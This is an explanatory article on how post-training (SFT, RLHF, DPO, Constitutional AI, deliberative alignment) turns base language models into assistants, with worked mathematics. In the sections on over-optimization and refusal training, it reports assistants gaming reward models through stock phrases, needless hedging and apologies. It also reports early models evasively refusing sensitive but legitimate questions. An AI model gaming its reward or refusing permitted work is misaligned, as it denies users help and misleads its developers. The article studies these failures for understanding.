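# How post-training turns a base language model into a polite assistant, and what is lost

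## What a base model does, and what post-training is meant to change

Post-training is the part of training that turns a language model from a program that continues text into an assistant that answers people. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns from trillions of words of ordinary writing. Much of what users notice about ChatGPT or Claude comes from post-training, such as their politeness, steady character, and refusal of some requests. Post-training also has drawbacks, which researchers measure by comparing a model before and after it.

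### Continuing text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is then a product of such steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the model's parameters so that the tokens that actually come next in its training text become more probable. Lambert (2026), in the teaching slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

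The training text comes from millions of writers, so to predict it well, the model has to infer from context what sort of writer produced each passage. Nothing in this procedure gives the model a persona of its own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who can write many characters. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses this ability to simulate internet users. The prompt is a raw Reddit thread that breaks off after a username, and the base model writes the next post as whichever user is named there.

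A base model continues a question as it would any other text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet would. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) describes giving the small base model Ministral-3-8B-Base the line "List three causes of World War I." The model produced what looked like a page from a homework-help site, with user numbers, timestamps from November 2013 and a heading for one answer. A base model can also continue a question with an answer, and the surrounding text determines how likely that is.

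Lambert's slides show how a base model and an assistant each continue from the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and then moves on to John McCain. The longer version in Lambert's textbook goes on to an executive order, a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties, and then to the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, produces "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

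Both outputs contain the right name, so post-training did not have to supply the fact. Unlike the base model, the assistant treats the unfinished sentence as a question, answers it, and stops.

### The chat template and the order of training

A base model continues text, so it can hold a conversation if it is given a transcript to continue. Before post-training became routine, developers relied on this alone. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which the prompt opened with fourteen sample conversations featuring a helpful assistant, and the base model then wrote the assistant's next line.

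The chat template makes that arrangement permanent by using a fixed set of markers to divide a conversation into turns. A system turn holds the developer's standing instructions, user turns hold the person's messages, and assistant turns hold the model's replies. The software wraps each message in its markers, adds the marker that opens a new assistant turn, and lets the model generate text until it produces the marker that closes the turn. The model is still continuing a document, but one of a very particular kind. Without the markers, even a post-trained model can go back to continuing text as a base model would. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without these markers, it continued the request as a line in a programmer's notebook file and filled in the file's metadata.

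Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document every stage in the making of one family of open models. The order is typical:

1. Pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly ordinary text.
2. Midtraining, which keeps the same objective but moves to 100 billion tokens of selected material, rich in mathematics, code and question answering. A shorter stage on long documents follows.
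3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers.
4. Preference training, which uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to score how much people would prefer an answer, then train the language model towards high scores; direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used for Olmo 3, learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.
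5. Verifiable-reward training, which is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code.

The last three stages make up post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, they took about 9 of the 56 days. Other developers repeat or reorder the stages, and Lambert describes a 2026 pattern in which they train several specialist models and then distil them into one (nine specialists for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot). The share of computing power used for post-training also varies. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, the model that popularized verifiable-reward training, used only about 5% as much computing power as pretraining. For reasoning models, the later stages can easily account for half the total, according to an article on post-training from the publisher O'Reilly.

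### Why developers do not ship base models

Companies publish base models for researchers and other developers but rarely put one in front of the public. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, shows why. According to the O'Reilly article, asking it why people like golden retrievers could produce similar questions about labradors and poodles instead of an answer. Users learned to type a few sample questions and answers first. This worked, but a stray space after the final "A:" changed the tokens and could make the model repeat "dogs" endlessly.

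Careful scaffolding still helps base models. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), Oh, Zeng and colleagues gave eight recent base models a simple system prompt and a forgiving parser for their commands. On a test of multi-step tool use, the average success rate in a single attempt nearly tripled, from 5.6% to 15.6%, but remained too low for a useful product.

A base model's tone is no more consistent than its instruction-following, because it depends on what kind of document the prompt resembles. A user who writes to it in distress may get sympathy or the kind of hostile reply found on internet forums. The model also has no consistent tendency to refuse harmful requests. Its training text includes abuse and dangerous instructions, and a prompt that looks like the start of such a text makes the model more likely to produce more of it. The O'Reilly article treats this as one of the main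 reasons for post-training, along with making the model easier to use and able to work through a hard problem before answering.

### "Base" is no longer a clean baseline

For many current models, comparing the base model with its assistant only roughly isolates the effect of post-training, because chat-like text is now included in earlier stages of training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked-out reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining. In training runs of equal length on an intermediate mix, including this material raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Developers who want a strong base model therefore have good reason to include it.

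They did leave out the special markers of the chat template. In trials that included the markers, the base model consistently emitted them, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the grading software could no longer find the answer. With the same template written in ordinary characters, the score fell only to 46.02. This affects how to read a result in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), where Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The paper treats the chat format as a product of post-training. But a base model can have read a great deal of dialogue and instruction without having met those markers, so gibberish is poor evidence that its training data contained neither.

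For a cleaner baseline, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's older davinci-002, because outsiders can't rule out that newer models such as Llama were trained on other models' outputs. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* announcement, most "base" releases include some instruction data in their training. Arcee therefore offers TrueBase, a checkpoint of a 400-billion-parameter model after 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data. TrueBase was probably still trained on a good deal of machine-generated text, since the full 17-trillion-token dataset drew on more than 8 trillion tokens of it and only 7 trillion tokens came after the checkpoint.

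If the base model has already absorbed some of the assistant's habits, any before-and-after test understates how much those habits differ from ordinary human text.

### Does post-training add, select or remove?

When an assistant behaves differently from its base model, there are three possible explanations. Post-training may have added a behaviour the base model could not produce. It may have selected a behaviour the base model sometimes produced and made it the usual one. Or it may have removed the alternatives, which is a stronger claim than that it made them rare.

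LIMA, a 2023 paper, is an early statement of the selection view. It showed that training on a thousand example answers could make a base model follow instructions well. It concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use, a claim known as the "superficial alignment hypothesis". Marks and colleagues similarly think that pretraining produces a repertoire of personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence, they cite internal features that keep the same meaning before and after post-training, including a direction associated with assistant-like characters that already exists in base models.

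Critics objected that on many tasks performance levels off only after a significant amount of further training, and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame much of the dispute on undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", and offer a definition instead. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with the model's help:

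C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

Nobody can compute this minimum, but the length of any working program is an upper bound. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to strong performance on some of the tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. Pretraining made strong performance possible, though getting the most out of a base model could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. This supports a weaker version of LIMA's claim that post-training selects from what the base model can already do, since gigabytes of adaptation are hard to describe as a choice of format.

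Most of the argument about reasoning depends on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If n recorded attempts include c successes, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) counts the ways to choose b items from a. If the base model catches up with the trained model as k grows, reinforcement learning has mainly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a clear example with 29 GSM8K problems that a small model answered incorrectly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts per problem.

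A theoretical argument supports the same view. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model and reinforces those that earn a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that if no sampled answer to a problem is ever right, there is nothing to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal proof that this kind of training makes no progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answers.

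But the model changes as it trains. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it succeeds about 60% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues along these lines that training on solvable sub-tasks builds reasoning paths that were absent from the base model. Whether a path that succeeds once in a thousand attempts counts as "absent" depends on how many attempts are allowed, and much of the dispute is over how many to allow.

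*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more telling experiment. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. If the training only sharpened the base model's existing preferences, sharpening them directly should work as well. It brought no consistent gain on these problems, partly because the sampler often fell into repetition or never reached a final answer. Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write everything except where the two models' top choices of next token differed, and used the trained model's choice at those points. These tokens, about 4% of the total, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to open with the word "Alright" recovered 35% by itself. After the same opening, using the base model's own top choice at the points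 of disagreement did much less than using the trained model's. The result partly supports both camps, because the base model can carry out nearly all of the reasoning but would seldom make the few decisions that redirect it without help.

Other evidence that post-training adds something new to the model is weaker. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that play no measurable part in reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a significant part by the end. This shows that the model began using these features for reasoning, and perhaps that training created them, but they might already have responded to other kinds of text in early checkpoints. The scale of training may matter more than any of this. Lambert, who long described post-training as drawing out what the base model already contains, now expects that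 description to hold only for lighter recipes as the computing power spent on reinforcement learning grows. Marks and colleagues also expect it to become less accurate.

Post-training also does more to character than select a persona, because the Assistant's preferences can affect text the model writes as the user. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user turn in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a request to help poison a city's water. The model completed the sentence with the outcome leading to the harmless task 88% of the time and the outcome leading to the poisoning request 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically split the probability about evenly between the two outcomes.

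Removal has had less attention, and the most striking figures come from Oh and colleagues, who compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three tests of tool use. In WebShop, a simulated online store, each model had 128 attempts per task. The base version of Google's gemma-4-31B never solved 12.4% of the tasks, and the post-trained version never solved 44.0%. The share of tasks solved on every attempt rose from none to 26.0%. The comparison is not quite even, since only the base models had extra scaffolding and the post-trained ones ran with their extended reasoning switched off. A model may also still be able to do a task it failed 128 times, because one that succeeds once in a thousand tries will fail all 128 about 88% of the time.

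## Training on example answers and on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the same objective as pretraining but trains on conversations in the chat template, with the loss computed only on the assistant's words. Preference training then works on whole answers instead of single tokens. The mathematics of the two methods shows that SFT roughly copies the habits in its data, while preference training can exaggerate them.

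### Imitating example answers

SFT needs prompts and an answer to each. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. Some came from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors had to write the earliest ones themselves, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions.

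Language models now write most example answers. The RLHF Book, the web edition of Lambert's textbook, describes two cases. The Allen Institute used about a million examples for Tülu 3, mostly text from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. For R1, DeepSeek built a set of about 800,000 examples, largely by sampling answers from its own partly trained model and keeping the good ones.

For a prompt x and an answer y, the software reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given everything before it. The loss is

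L_SFT = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions. A token adds 0.01 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 99%, 0.69 if 50% and 4.6 if 1%. Most of the correction therefore comes where the example differs from what the model would have written, such as a direct reply where it predicted another quiz question. The answer includes the marker that ends the turn, so the model also learns to stop.

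SFT makes small updates to the model. For OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, the peak learning rate in SFT was a thirtieth of the rate in pretraining. SFT also works quickly. In an exercise from the RLHF Book, a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model trains on No Robots, a set of about 10,000 examples written by people. The model rambles and repeats the prompt at first, but after a few hundred steps it answers concisely and stops.

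This loss doesn't measure whether an answer is good. An opening pleasantry counts in the same way as the fact that follows it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that if every prompt has a single target answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer with certainty. If different writers answer similar prompts differently, the loss is lowest when the model matches their proportions. For example, if seven writers in ten begin by acknowledging the question, a model that fits the data perfectly will do so seven times in ten. A narrow voice after SFT therefore mostly reflects narrow examples, and a developer can widen the voice by changing the examples.

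In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in unusual detail how they made their examples sound alike. They took 750 of their 1,000 examples from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, referred to other answers, or were written in the first person. They changed wikiHow's usual opening, "This article", to "The following answer". They were wary of Reddit because its most popular replies are often jokes. They wrote another 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, and many of these acknowledge the question before answering it.

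Each of these filters has a sensible reason behind it. Together they remove the original writers' short replies, personal experience and most of their humour, and the remaining data doesn't show the model that anything is missing.

### Is a thousand examples enough?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether these thousand examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, were enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them to produce LIMA, then asked crowd workers to compare its answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. The workers judged LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google's Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through RLHF, in 65%.

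Further experiments on a smaller model suggested that the quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more answers of the same kind made little difference. Just thirty handwritten dialogues greatly improved conversation over several turns.

The result was impressive for 2023, but the test suited the training data. Most of the test prompts came from the paper's co-authors, who had been in considerable contact with the colleagues writing the training prompts. Nearly all the test prompts called for advice, explanation or creative writing, which readers judge largely by impression.

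Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment on tasks with right answers. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of the test problems right and the other got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it chose the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the more accurate copy 0.24%.

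On questions that require several facts in sequence, the specialized copy was again more accurate, by 36% to 21%, and this time GPT-4o preferred it, by 57% to 20%. The mathematics result is still a reason to be cautious about preference training, which relies on the same kind of judgment.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to several thousand. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, with no sign of levelling off at a thousand.

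This is evidence against the figure of a thousand, but it doesn't show whether the further examples added skill or selected skill the model already had. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who measure adaptation by program length, don't set a length below which an adaptation counts as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one.

A developer can set an assistant's manner with a few hundred or a thousand examples. Skills take many more. The RLHF Book gives around a million prompts as a good starting point for the later stages, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that. It also says that Meta would not have trained its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. If manner takes so little data, a handful of people can set the tone for everyone who uses the model, though this gets less attention than the argument over skills.

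### From comparisons to a reward score

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model answers to copy but none to avoid. It also requires someone to write good answers, which is harder than recognizing them. In preference training, a rater only has to compare several answers to the same prompt and say which is best. The training signal applies to the answer as a whole.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, which takes less work than collecting each comparison separately. The contractors also graded each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes, including one for answers that would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, so a polite service tone was part of what they were hired to judge.

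The contractors had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers, but they agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Most comparisons had a single rater. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects these people, the researchers who instructed them and OpenAI's early customers, rather than any broader "human values".

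One of their examples shows an instruction to contractors affecting the model's answers. OpenAI had told the contractors to reward humility about what one can know. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, even though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the contractors favoured answers that hedged and that the reward model learned this preference.

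To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics for ranking items by paired contests. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

When two answers have the same score, raters split evenly between them. When the scores differ by one point, raters choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and at three points they choose it 95% of the time. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these percentages, so the zero point is arbitrary.

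The reward model is a language model whose last layer now produces a single number instead of token probabilities. For each pair with a winner w and a loser l, its loss is

L_RM = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 when it scores the winner one point below. OpenAI trained on the comparisons only once, because repeated passes made the reward model memorize them. In a separate check, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by other contractors, so they had learned preferences that the group shared and not just individual quirks.

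A single score discards information. Suppose 60% of raters firmly want short answers and 40% firmly want long ones. The short answer ends up 0.4 points ahead. The gap would be the same if every rater only slightly preferred short answers. The score doesn't distinguish strong disagreement among raters from a weak preference they all share, so the next step treats both the same way.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

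RLHF next trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. For InstructGPT, the software drew a prompt from a set of 31,000, the assistant wrote an answer, and the reward model scored it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the assistant's parameters in small steps to make higher-scoring answers more probable.

Left to itself, this process would find the reward model's mistakes. The reward model has seen only ordinary answers, and its scores for strange ones mean little. Developers therefore add the KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting point. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the starting model, which is usually the model after SFT. For a given prompt, training seeks the π that maximizes

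J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π and π₀ assign the same probabilities and grows as π favours answers that are unlikely under π₀. A larger β gives the penalty less weight, so β measures optimization pressure.

The best π has an exact form, and finding it takes only a few lines. Multiplying J by β does not change which π is best, and it allows both sums to go under one logarithm:

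β J(π) = −Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(β r(y))) )

The quantities π₀(y) e^(β r(y)) do not add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide by it, which gives a proper set of probabilities:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(β r(y)) / Z

Substituting this into the previous line gives

β J(π) = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are the same. Since Z does not depend on π, J is highest when π equals π*. At this optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability times e^(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

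In a simple example, a prompt has two possible answers, one blunt and one polite. Each starts with a probability of 50%, and the polite one scores one point higher. At β = 1, the polite answer's odds grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, which raises its probability to 73%. Its odds grow twentyfold at β = 3 and nearly 150-fold at β = 5. The table also shows a case where the polite answer starts out rare and one where raters barely prefer it.

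| β | Raters prefer polite 73% of the time; it starts at 50% | Raters prefer polite 73% of the time; it starts at 10% | Raters prefer polite 55% of the time; it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 73% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If the model starts out equally likely to be polite or blunt, then at β = 1 it is polite exactly as often as raters prefer politeness. At higher values of β, it exaggerates their preference. For example, if raters prefer the blunt answer 27 times in 100, the model at β = 5 is blunt less than once in 100 answers. Dierking and colleagues point out that even small gaps in reward grow as β does, until every answer but the top-scoring one has almost no chance. A high β exaggerates a slight preference for longer answers, or for answers that agree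 with the rater, in the same way.

The last row of the table is not extreme. Ouyang and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.02, which corresponds to β = 50. At that setting, a 55–45 preference becomes odds of about 23,000 to 1 at the optimum. InstructGPT's training will have stopped well short of that optimum, so the figure describes what the objective favors, not how the finished model behaved.

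Many papers use β for the inverse of what it means here, so readers comparing them need to check the definition. In Ouyang and colleagues, the RLHF Book and most work on DPO, β is the weight on the KL penalty, so a larger β means less pressure. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward by a constant c instead of using β, and c is the inverse of β as used here.

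The formula also implies that, at the optimum, every answer the starting model could give remains possible, because multiplying a probability by a positive number never produces zero. At β = 5 the blunt answer still appears about once in 150 attempts. At β = 50, with the same one-point gap, users would never see it without changing the prompt, so they would find it hard to tell whether it had been removed. Answers with equal scores keep their original proportions, so a model could in principle become reliably polite and otherwise stay as varied as before. But a reward model seldom gives two different answers exactly the same score, and a large β turns small, arbitrary gaps into strong preferences.

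Training may not reach the optimum if the starting model seldom gives the rewarded answer. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for reproducing one exact film quotation, with no reward for a near miss. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. They argue that all-or-nothing rewards cause this difficulty, and that partial credit can lead a model to behaviour it almost never showed at first. A reward model gives every answer a graded score, so this should be less of a problem in preference training than in training on checkable tasks.

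The method worked by the measure OpenAI cared about, which was contractors' preferences. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included sample answers. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. The final training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI then used nearly the same method for ChatGPT.

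### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, drops the reward model and, with it, the loop of generating and scoring new answers. It starts from the formula for the optimum and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = (1/β) [log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + log Z]

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, which is fortunate because nobody could compute a sum over every possible answer. What remains is a loss that involves only the model in training and the starting model:

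L_DPO = −log σ( (1/β) [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))] )

The bracket measures how far training has raised the probability of the winner relative to that of the loser. In the earlier example, DPO uses a different method from RLHF but exaggerates the raters' preference by the same amount. If raters favor the polite answer 73 to 27, the loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals 1. At β = 5, the bracket must then equal 5, so the odds of the polite answer grow by a factor of e⁵ and its probability ends at 99%.

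The guarantee assumes many judgments of every pair, including those where raters disagreed. Real datasets often have one judgment per pair, which makes the raters look unanimous. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of β. Only conflicting pairs and stopping training early limit how far the gap widens. Some variants of DPO address this by assuming that a certain share of the labels are wrong.

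A second weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the winner and the loser. Suppose the winner falls from 20% to 10% while the loser falls from 20% to 1%. The winner is now ten times as likely as the loser, so the loss is lower, even though the model gives the preferred answer half as often. The other 29 percentage points have gone to answers that no rater saw. According to the RLHF Book, both probabilities commonly fall during DPO, and it is still unclear how much this matters in practice.

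Models trained with DPO also usually learn from answers that other models wrote. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the preferred answers from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. This is cheap and it works, but no person chose between the answers, so "better" means closer to how a large Qwen model writes. In controlled comparisons, reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better than DPO. Many developers still use DPO because it is simple to run and changes to the data usually matter more than changes to the algorithm.

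### The developer's choices

The mathematics leaves open who supplies the data and how hard to push, and developers differ on both.

Developers have good reason to use a stronger model to write example answers. Its answers cost little, and on most subjects the RLHF Book rates them above what human writers can produce at scale. But models trained on the same stronger model's answers all pick up its phrasing along with its knowledge. Critics also warn of model collapse, in which models repeatedly trained on machine-written text lose rare facts and styles. The evidence for this comes mainly from models trained on their own unfiltered output, and mixing sources and removing duplicates largely prevents collapse. Human writers are still worth paying for the hardest problems, and for example answers when a developer doesn't want its model to sound like another one.

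There is less agreement about who should rate the answers. A small team of contractors can learn detailed instructions and ask questions as they work, which is why OpenAI kept its team small. But contractors are expensive. The RLHF Book describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one and says to expect much of the early data to be wasted. Ordinary users are closer to the people the assistant will serve, but a thumbs-up records what pleased someone at the time. Model raters are cheap and consistent, and developers can have them judge by written principles, as Anthropic does in Constitutional AI. However, they have their own biases, including toward long answers and text like their own. Academic studies find that training on model judgments works about as well as training on human ones, yet the leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

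Raters' instructions need as much care as their selection. During training, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation it reversed this order to reflect what it really cared about, so it graded the model on different priorities from those it had used in training. It also matters, though less, whether people judge the answers to their own prompts. This makes long conversations practical to collect, but it encourages people to reward agreement with themselves.

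The right β depends on how far the developer trusts the reward. A low β keeps more of the starting model's variety, and more of its faults. A high β makes the model more reliable, which matters where a lapse does harm. An assistant that is civil to distressed users 73% of the time is not good enough. But a high β also amplifies every error in the reward model along with what it gets right. In verifiable-reward training, where the reward is harder to fool, several developers have dropped the KL penalty altogether, which is equivalent to setting β to infinity. That is reasonable for mathematics but a poor choice for tone, where the reward comes only from a model built from people's impressions.

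Stopping training earlier has partly the same effect as raising β. Dierking and colleagues count both extra training steps and a weaker penalty as pressure, and a short run with a high β may move the model less than a long run with a low one. Training for too long risks over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising after the answers have begun to get worse. Anthropic demonstrated a version of this in 2022 by splitting its comparisons in half and building a reward model from each half. It trained an assistant against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. In early chatbots, the symptoms of over-optimization included stock openings like "Certainly!", needless hedging and constant apologies.

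A held-out reward model can help detect problems, but it reflects the raters' preferences and so cannot detect a fault that all of them liked. Even SFT has no neutral criterion for when to stop. InstructGPT's predictions of held-out example answers began to worsen after one pass through the data, but OpenAI continued for 16 passes because people preferred the results. Zhou and colleagues also found that prediction error did not indicate quality, and picked their final version by hand, using 50 prompts they had written.

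## Teaching the model when to refuse

Developers use example answers, comparisons and a reward to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, just as they do to teach it tone. The wording of a refusal is easy to teach, since one stock sentence fits almost any prompt. It is much harder to teach the model which prompts to refuse, because harmful and harmless requests often share most of their words.

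### From refusal examples to Constitutional AI

The simplest method is SFT on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Developers usually mix in harmless prompts with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the combined loss as

L = α × (loss on harmful prompts with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless prompts with helpful answers)

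A larger α puts more weight on refusing.

Preference training came next. For its early assistants, Anthropic asked crowd workers to provoke the model into harmful replies and then pick the more harmful of two replies. A reply that avoids the subject is seldom the more harmful one, so the reward model learned to score evasion highly. Comparing replies only on harm does not reward explaining an objection or helping with the legitimate part of a request. The resulting assistants answered many sensitive questions with just "I can't answer that", and sometimes kept evading for the rest of the conversation.

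Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) aimed for an assistant that was harmless without being evasive and would explain why it objected to a request. The method also replaced human judgments of harm with those of a model guided by a short list of written principles called the constitution.

In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt, often in a harmful way. The developers have it criticize its answer using one of the principles, then rewrite the answer to address the criticism. They repeat this with other principles and use the revised answers as examples for SFT.

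In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model chooses the answer that better fits a given principle, and the probability it assigns to each choice becomes the label. The reward model learns harmlessness from these comparisons and helpfulness from human ones. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

Developers can write principles that require more than the absence of harm. Anyone can read those principles, whereas the standard behind thousands of crowd workers' choices is hard to inspect. But the method depends on a reward model, so over-optimization is still possible. When Anthropic trained for too long, the model became harsh with users or added stock reassurance to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude is much longer and has a broader purpose.

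### Reasoning about a written policy

In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the training data, but the finished assistant doesn't work through them before it answers. Deliberative alignment trains the model to work through a written safety policy before answering. OpenAI introduced the method in December 2024 and used it for its reasoning models o1 and o3. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

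Each category of risk, such as privacy, has its own policy. To make training examples, the developers attach the relevant policy to a prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering. They record both the reasoning and the answer, and use a second model, which is also given the policy, to filter out unsafe answers. Then they remove the policy from the prompts and run SFT on the remaining examples. Because the model has to produce reasoning that refers to a policy it can't see, it learns the policy's content and learns to apply it. The developers then use reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on whether the model refused when it should have.

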